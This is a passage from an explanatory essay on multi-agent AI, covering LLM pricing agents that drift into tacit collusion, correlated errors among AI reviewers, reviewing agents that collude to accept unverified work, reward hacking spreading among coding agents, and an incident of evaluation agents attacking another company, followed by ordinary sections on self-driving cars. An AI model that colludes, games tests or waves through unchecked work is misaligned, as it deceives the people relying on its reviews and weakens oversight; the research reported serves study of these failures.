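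Punishing sellers for high prices alone would also leave some of them with no good way to comply. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, seller A charged nearly $1 because that was the best reply to its rival's prices. It could avoid a penalty only by giving up profit, and it had no way to know what price the authority would accept. Prices can also rise together for innocent reasons, such as more expensive crude oil. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint, who warned nine years earlier that the law was ill-suited to colluding algorithms, now worries that legal doctrine may reach too far.

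Market investigations look better suited than fines to dealing with tacit collusion, because they let an authority change how a market works without first proving that any seller did wrong. The authority still has to find the markets that need attention.

### Looking for signs of collusion

The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion and using the results alongside other evidence. Its statement doesn't include a false alarm rate, but a simulation gives some idea of how difficult screening is.

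Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment, running each of the same two prompts 21 times. With the prompt that warned against undermining profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level, but 29% of runs ended above it.

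Suppose an investigator wants to find sellers using the first prompt, and flags every market above the competitive price. If 50 out of 1,000 markets use that prompt and the rest use the other, the investigator will flag about 38 of the 50 and about 271 of the remaining 950. Only about one flag in eight will be correct. Many of the other flagged markets will also have high prices, but the first prompt won't be the reason.

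A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the markets the investigator is looking for. In a real market, the investigator would also have to estimate the competitive price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, add that screening requires data on the whole market and may not reveal which agent is responsible.

Investigators might instead read what the agents write before setting a price. Lee and Park tested nine language models and found no reliable relationship between how accurately a model's written reasoning matched its pricing and how much it colluded. They concluded that reading the reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard.

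Authorities may also struggle to access an agent's reasoning or code. Companies often treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports proposals in South Korea to let court-appointed experts inspect the algorithms of companies under suspicion.

### Warnings, penalties and enforced rules

Prevention would reduce the need for detection. The CMA advises businesses to consider testing how their agents respond to different prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion. Garra tested a similar idea by warning agents in the prompt that the market was being monitored, and compared this with two interventions that changed the market itself.

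One was a hidden penalty modelled on the damages that a cartel might have to pay. Each period, a seller kept only

$$\pi - \phi X.$$

Here $\pi$ is the seller's profit that period, $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which depends on how far the average market price is above the competitive level, and $X$ is a running measure of how much the seller has overcharged. A seller that overcharges for longer therefore faces a larger penalty. The agents saw only their reduced profits.

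The other intervention added a third seller that set random prices centred on the competitive price for two sellers. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each figure is an average over seven runs.

| Intervention | Prompt protecting profitability | Prompt mentioning undercutting | Runs above competitive price, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
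| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed more than half of the price increase under the first prompt, but most runs still ended above the competitive price. The hidden penalty worked better, even though the agents' notes showed no clear sign that they had recognised it. Under the first prompt, the penalty took an average of about 5% of their profits over the last 50 periods.

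These results come from one model and very few runs. The penalty formula also relied on the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority wouldn't know. An authority that underestimated the competitive price would punish honest sellers. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but some of that came from more competition, and prices fell below the competitive level for the new market. Garra did not retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against collusion would work.

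Prompts helped even less in a larger experiment. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where two agents could divide the products between them, as in the earlier *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. It compared agents under no special rules, agents whose prompts banned collusion, and agents subject to enforced rules. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of models, three of which combined different models.

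The enforced rules were in a public document that listed the permitted states of the market, the penalties for leaving them and how a seller could return to good standing. One program checked market results for signs of collusion, and another imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly.

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) without special rules to 5 runs (5.6%) with enforced rules. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. Garra's warning may have worked better because it mentioned monitoring, but the two experiments also used different markets and models.

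The reduction in measured collusion under enforced rules may overstate the benefit to customers. Enforcement and measurement both relied on signs such as how far each seller specialised in one product, so agents could improve their score by avoiding those signs. Where specialising lowers costs, a rule against it could also raise prices.

Someone would also need the power to impose the penalties. An online marketplace might have it, because it can see its sellers' prices and sales and can require sellers to follow its rules. A competition authority could not easily impose the same penalties on petrol stations under a law that requires proof of an agreement.

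## When agents that check each other are not independent

Language models now produce code and documents faster than people can read them, so organisations often have a second agent review the first one's work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who ask one coding agent for a draft and another to inspect it before accepting the change. When Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws, the agents reviewed each other's findings and a separate agent made the final decision, according to its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

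A review helps only if the reviewer notices faults that the author missed. If both miss the same fault, they agree that the work is fine, and someone reading the result can't tell whether they are right.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose each agent misses a certain kind of fault with probability $p$ (the author misses a fault by leaving it in). Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard result to this situation. When the agents have equal miss rates, it gives

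$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the chance that two independent agents both miss the fault, and the second is what the correlation adds. With $p = 0.1$, independent agents both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. With $r = 0.5$, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. An independent reviewer catches 90% of the faults the author misses, while a correlated reviewer catches only 45%, even though each reviewer misses 10% of faults when tested alone.

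Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps if the correlation comes from something they all share, such as training data. Suppose this shared cause makes every agent miss 5.26% of faults, and each agent independently misses 5% of the rest. These numbers reproduce the example above, with a miss rate of 10% for one agent and 5.5% for two. A third agent lowers the miss rate only to 5.28%, and adding more agents can't bring it below 5.26%.

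Using a different model removes some shared causes of failure, but some faults are hard for any system to avoid. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, all written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are hard for any program to handle.

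### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the mistakes that language models share. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairs.

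When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Suppose a reviewer solves the problem again and approves the work if the two answers match. On questions like Helm's, it would approve 60% of the wrong answers in cases where it also got the question wrong.

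Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those features. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

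The $r$ in the formula depends on how often two models are wrong about the same item, and it differs from the measure Kim and colleagues used. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated $r$ for newer models picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 in the example. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

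Choosing models from different companies made little difference in that study. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among eleven models of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

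Larger panels can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. (The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.)

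Experiments give some support for using a different model as a reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

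Xiang and colleagues' results also show how much the reviewer's ability matters. Their reviewers could rewrite a program but couldn't run it. Before review, Claude Opus 4.7's programs passed on 91.4% of 116 tasks. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it raised their pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed only three and broke 13 working ones, lowering their pass rate to 82.8%. The formula counts only missed faults, so it leaves out the harm a reviewer does by breaking working programs.

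Using one AI model to oversee another depends on the same independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, so this independence may become harder to achieve.

### When both reviewers stop following the rule

Two agents that could each spot a fault may still fail together if both stop checking properly. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that repeatedly verified each other's work. Each episode had three steps:

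1. Each agent tested a short program and recorded whether it had a bug.
2. The agents sent each other two messages of up to 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepted or rejected the other's work.

The rule allowed an agent to accept work only based on its partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and could never fit, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule. But the agents earned points when their verdict matched whether the work was correct. The work was usually correct, so agents earned more points by accepting it.

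Pairs that never received this reward never accepted each other's work. Rewarded pairs began to accept short summaries in place of the log, which Cahyono counts as collusion when both agents do it. The agents could message each other, but only 9 of the 45 pairs studied began colluding by explicit agreement. Most drifted into it, much as pricing agents can settle on high prices without a deal.

Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how often both agents accepted in later episodes, with 15 pairs for each model.

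| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
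| Reward stops and both agents' memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent appears completely successful in the table only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept it too. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent colluded, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of new agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, so using different models was not enough on its own to prevent it.

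The agents kept colluding because they remembered earlier episodes. Deleting part of that memory usually did not stop them, but GPT-6 Luna pairs stopped colluding when they lost their past messages.

Cahyono then fixed the original problem by removing the character limit and telling the agents that they could send complete logs. The fix worked at once. When Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work, partners that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, and partners with wiped memories accepted none. The agents had been accepting summaries because they could not approve good work under the rule. With full logs, they could both follow the rule and earn the reward. The penalties had not resolved this conflict, because an agent that rejected correct work still lost points.

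The word "collusion" may suggest more deceit than the experiment found. In a smaller test, an auditor asked colluding GPT-6 Luna agents whether the full log had arrived. They truthfully said no all 60 times, although their partner lost points as a result. Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. When five GPT-6 Luna pairs searched databases instead of testing programs, telling them that the reward had stopped almost ended the collusion.

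### How cheating spreads by example

Agents can also pick up misconduct without exchanging messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each programming problem came with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

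In most of the experiments, agents could only observe each other. They could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted the code. Some experiments also let agents chat.

GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. These records came from live teammates, so part of the gap could reflect problems that made cheating more likely across the whole team. Vaid tested the effect of seeing an accepted cheat more directly by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted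 cheat.

The 44% rate without any cheat to copy seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, where agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they saw this sentence but no teammates' work, compared with 4 of 68 who saw neither. The agents apparently treated acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

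An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. The cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated too. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. This reviewer would look excellent by the formula, because the formula leaves out what other agents learn from rejected work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had been accepted, and one planted agent always cheated. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. (Vaid assigned a cheating neighbour only to the six agents around the planted one, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records.)

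In networks where honest agents stayed silent, so that the others could only observe, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The timing of a warning also mattered. In smaller teams with a chat, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if the record didn't show whether it had.

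Claude's good result may not hold in other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models on coding tasks until they cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples. After ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. These agents could see the code but didn't exchange messages with the model that wrote it. A separate reviewing agent let fewer cheats through but also rejected some genuine solutions.

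Something similar has happened outside such experiments. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent, in its reasoning, cited its peers' participation as grounds to continue. The agents had found a way to leave each other messages, so they were not merely observing one another. Anderson adds that they had probably been looking for ways to cheat before they found the messages, in which case their peers' example may have encouraged the misconduct without starting it.

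## Cars, pedestrians and other road users: acting with people who cannot be asked

When a self-driving car approaches a crossing, it and the pedestrian have only each other's movements to go on, whereas the coding agents that copied each other's cheats could read each other's work. Each would usually like to go first but would much rather wait than collide. If neither randomizes, the equilibria are "car first" and "pedestrian first", and the car and pedestrian may have a few seconds to settle on one.

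Unlike the two people in the corridor problem, who had to choose blind, they can watch each other while they decide.

### How movement settles who goes first

Drivers signal mostly by how they move their vehicles. A pedestrian can tell whether a driver will probably wait by whether she brakes well before she needs to or holds her speed. At a junction without lights, a driver edges forward to show that she intends to go next. These signals are believable because they change what the car can do next. A car that has slowed to walking pace can easily stop, whereas a driver who flashes her headlights may still be travelling too fast to stop.

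Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe a study by Felbel and colleagues in which drivers on German motorways kept a spoken diary about lane changes. Of the communication they described, 42% relied on implicit cues such as a car's movement forwards or sideways, 45% concerned the context, such as the spacing between vehicles, and only 13% involved explicit signals such as indicators. (These shares reflect what drivers mentioned, which may differ from what affected their decisions.)

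The cues change as a driver and a pedestrian get closer. Pedestrians signal their intention to cross mainly through head movements early in an encounter, and through walking speed later. Pipkorn and colleagues found that both sides signalled in 60% of encounters between American drivers and pedestrians, usually at the start. After that, only one of them was still signalling. Lee and Domeyer report that drivers in a simulator steered slightly towards pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not.

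Braking is the clearest of these signals, but its meaning depends on the situation. In *Interaction at Intersections*, Harkin ran two laboratory experiments and a field study on turning cars. A turning car has to slow down anyway, so slowing doesn't show that it will yield. Even so, pedestrians and cyclists behaved more confidently and felt safer when the car braked early and continuously, and became more cautious when it moved abruptly.

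Pedestrians also adjust for things the car can't control. In a study of 281 people, Coventry University (2025) found that pedestrians were more willing to cross in front of an automated car when it was driving uphill, the weather was sunny, or the car was small and far away. It suggests that cars should drive more cautiously in riskier conditions and start slowing sooner.

Pedestrians often don't realise that a car is driving itself. In one of the field studies that Lee and Domeyer review, a hidden driver operated an apparently driverless car, and only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists thought it was automated. In another, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver's seat looked empty, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them. People will therefore tend to interpret a self-driving car's movements as they would a human driver's, even if the car slows down for a reason no human driver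 would have.

### Why a careful robot freezes

A robot in a crowd has the same problem with many people at once. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause explained in 2010 why the robot fails if it predicts where each person will go and then looks for a path that avoids them all. They called this failure the freezing robot problem.

Suppose a person is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. The robot can't be sure of the person's path, so it allows for half a metre of drift on each side for every second it predicts ahead. Three seconds ahead, the region where the person might be is 3 metres wide and fills the corridor. No path is certain to be safe, so the robot stops, even though the two could easily pass each other.

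Better predictions help in sparse crowds, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone would otherwise walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. People would normally open one, but the robot treats them as obstacles that never make room, so it stops or takes a long detour. Evasive detours can be worse than stopping. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

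Trautman's solution was to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's. Write $f_R$ for a possible path of the robot and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for possible paths of the people around it. The probability of a combination of paths is proportional to

$$\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R)\, p(f_1) \cdots p(f_n).$$

Each $p$ measures how likely that path would be if the walker were alone. The extra term $\psi$ lowers the probability of combinations in which two walkers come too close. It multiplies together, for every pair of walkers at every moment, a factor

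$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between them, $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other, and $h$ sets the safety margin. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor is 0 if two walkers are in the same place and close to 1 if they are far apart.

The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and takes the next step of its own. When two people approach side by side, the most probable combination may be that each moves over a little and the robot passes between them. This resembles team reasoning, because the robot works out what the whole group will do and then does its own part.

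In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres through whoever was there, and the team collected 488 runs over about three months. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the method. A simpler planner that reacted to nearby obstacles failed once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.

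The robot's first design was so inconspicuous that diners hardly noticed it in a crowd. The team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can't make room for a robot they haven't seen, so its appearance was part of the method. (An operator also stayed within a few metres in case of emergency, which probably influenced how the crowd behaved.)

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that pedestrians may also block a robot's view of the landmarks it uses to work out where it is.

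### The danger of expecting people to yield

A robot that relies on people to make room will sometimes meet someone who doesn't. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes its predictions of people are correct, and write that "presumably, this is untrue". A wrong prediction does little harm when the robot is slow and has an operator beside it, but it can do more harm in a car, which is heavier and faster.

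Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, developed a planner for cars that predicts how a pedestrian will respond to the car's speed. It first calculates the pedestrian's spare time, $T$, which is how long the car needs to reach the crossing point minus how long the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path. It then predicts that the pedestrian will walk at a fraction

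$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-c)}}$$

of normal speed, where a higher $c$ describes a more cautious person. Varga and colleagues also treat this fraction as the probability that the pedestrian crosses.

Suppose the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second, so it will arrive in four seconds. The pedestrian is one second from its path, which leaves three seconds to spare. With $c = 2$, the probability of crossing is about 73%. This rises to 88% if the car slows to 4 metres per second and falls to 27% if it speeds up to 10 metres per second.

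A planner that minimised only travel time would therefore tend to speed up, because the formula predicts that the pedestrian will then probably wait. Varga and colleagues' planner counteracts this by also penalising harsh acceleration, departures from its target speed and getting too close to the pedestrian. But the formula has no term for whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian in this example were looking at a phone, the planner would have one second to detect it.

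Varga and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator with 25 people, who could choose to cross or wait. They compared it with a cautious controller that ignored the pedestrian's likely reactions and with one that followed simple rules about the pedestrian's intentions. The two controllers that considered intentions generally got through the encounter faster than the cautious one, and participants tended to prefer them, but they left smaller safety margins. The new planner and the simple rules performed about equally on most measures, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the more elaborate prediction.

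A planner can limit the danger by using its prediction to choose how to approach while always keeping enough distance to stop if the prediction is wrong. This loses some of the time the prediction would save, and in a dense enough crowd it brings back the freezing problem.

### Cars that respond to the other driver

An automated car has to predict how a person will react, while the person is also trying to predict the car. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied how drivers feel about automated cars that do or don't respond to them. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City drove through virtual junctions without traffic lights, where an automated car always arrived at about the same time.

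The automated car behaved in one of three ways. In the responsive version, software trained on encounters between human drivers repeatedly decided whether to go or keep slowing, depending on what the participant did. The "always yield" car slowed to a constant low speed as it approached, and the "never yield" car drove straight through. Each participant had 12 encounters, and the analysis covers the 544 encounters in which participants said they had noticed the other car. The table shows, in points on the questionnaire's scales, how ratings of the responsive car differed from those of the other two.

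| Participant's feeling | Compared with "always yield" | Compared with "never yield" |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | +0.55 | +0.90 |
| Stress | −0.49 | −0.78 |
| Hesitance | −0.39 | +0.02 (no clear difference) |

The behaviour that sounds most polite made people hesitate most. One participant couldn't tell whether the slow car was waiting or just crossing slowly. Another said the car was like the Waymo cars they had met in San Francisco, where both vehicles would stop for up to 30 seconds and the participant would usually go first. Many called the car that never yielded aggressive or reckless, but some found it easy to deal with because they could tell what it would do.

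These results don't show that yielding itself confuses people. The "always yield" car kept creeping towards the junction and then drove through it, so it never clearly gave way. A car that came to a full stop early might have done much better. The published results also cover only what people said they felt, so they don't show whether responsive cars would have fewer crashes.

Under the New York rule that Yang and colleagues cite, when two cars reach such a junction together, the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. When interviewees were asked how they decide whether to yield, only four of the 50 mentioned this rule, while 46 mentioned who arrived first. Many also believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning, whichever side it comes from. A self-driving car that follows the written rule could therefore surprise drivers who follow a different convention,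 much like the Hanabi agents that met partners with different codes.

### What outside displays add

Developers could give the car a more explicit signal, such as a light or screen that shows it is yielding, but the pedestrian couldn't use it to reply.

Displays do have benefits. In a virtual reality study by Lau and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer summarise, people started crossing earliest and trusted the car most when a display showed both that the car was automated and that it was yielding. But when the car showed the yielding signal and didn't yield, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the car had no display, or one that only showed it was automated. Three people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that some pedestrians will trust a display over the car's movement.

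Timing also matters. Gwak and colleagues tested a display that showed other drivers that a merging truck was automated. When it appeared at the start of the merge, it distracted drivers, who found the truck harder to avoid and changed lanes more abruptly. When it appeared 300 metres earlier, drivers had more time to use the information and found the truck easier to avoid, with no loss of safety.

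A display is also visible to people it wasn't meant for. If a car displays a message telling one pedestrian to cross, a second pedestrian may follow it and walk in front of a vehicle in the next lane. Guidance from ISO, the international standards body, recommends that displays match the car's motion, give no advice to other road users, and use no more than three messages. The guidance leaves open whether cars need displays. A sign that reads "stopping" as the car slows would meet the first two recommendations, but it would mostly repeat what the braking had already shown.

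### The San Francisco blackout

The best documented case of robotaxis standing still occurred during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Signals began failing around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions until a reply came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

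Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind other vehicles, not at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, appears to have counted stops as cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It also reported that at least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them.

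A simple queue shows how a system that had worked all afternoon could fail within an hour. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. Suppose each can answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars get a quick answer. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take almost nine minutes to reach the front. (The answering speed and request rates are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city some key details of its operations.)

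Each car's caution made sense on its own, as with the commuters who all saw the same traffic tip. Asking for confirmation at one broken signal takes a few seconds. But the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask, and they all depended on the same group of people to answer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several vehicles. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records miss many incidents, but it also says it can't easily separate the cars' effects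 from those of the blackout.

### Known causes and guesses

Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests delayed replies and left some cars waiting. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had reached a similar view within days, telling Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Other explanations have less support. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed, but in its filing Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had also suggested a lost connection, along with two other possibilities, and labelled all three as speculation. The other two were that cars may have rejected the remote staff's suggestions, and that Waymo may have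 sorted and assigned the requests badly, making the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's account is consistent with the last possibility but doesn't confirm it.

Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is waiting for a reply and car B is stuck behind it, answering B first won't get either car moving, but a queue that handles requests in the order they arrive wouldn't show that A has to go first. The cars could also have blocked one another in a circle, like the philosophers who each held one fork, but nothing in the public record shows that they did.

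Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to handle its own failures without a person taking over. Smith says a car that stops in traffic to await help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests for help.

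Much less is known about the standoff in Miami Beach in 2026. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymos sitting motionless at a junction, apparently each trying to turn, as traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right and bystanders cheer. The video does not establish why the cars stopped. They may well have been running the same software, and the standoff resembles the deadlock of two identical robots at a doorway, but one car could instead have been waiting for remote staff or have detected something the camera missed. Waymo did not immediately comment, and the date is unclear.

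Several other incidents involved more than one car, but for different or unknown reasons:

- In Atlanta, residents of a cul-de-sac put up a standing sign to slow traffic, and a dozen or more Waymos piled up there, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*. The sign seems to have set it off, but the report doesn't explain why so many cars kept arriving.
- In Culver City, Waymos repeatedly got stuck on the same right turn in March 2026. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* gives no established cause.
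- After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos sat in traffic for so long that some ran out of battery. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which would have trapped human drivers too.

Only the blackout has a documented cause that involves many cars acting alike. Videos of the other incidents show that cars can get stuck together, but not that they were waiting for each other.

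### The crash record

The same cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the cities where it operates covers about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists come from the same company data, as reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

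The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million miles of driving. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives the main results.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
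| Waymo | Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer |
| Waymo | Cyclist injured | 86% fewer |
| IIHS | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | Only one vehicle involved | 85% fewer |

Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. A 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the exact percentage could easily change, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck.

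Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. To make the two comparable, IIHS researchers counted only incidents that would probably have led to a police report if a person had been driving, which were 22% of the 736 they reviewed from all companies. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

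Critics quoted by Infobae say the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Part of Waymo's advantage may come from good automatic braking rather than better judgement about other people. The IIHS figures offer some support for this. If single-vehicle crashes fell by 85% and all crashes fell by 68%, crashes between vehicles must have fallen by less than 68%. Waymo's advantage is therefore smaller when another driver is involved, though many of those crashes may have been the other driver's fault.

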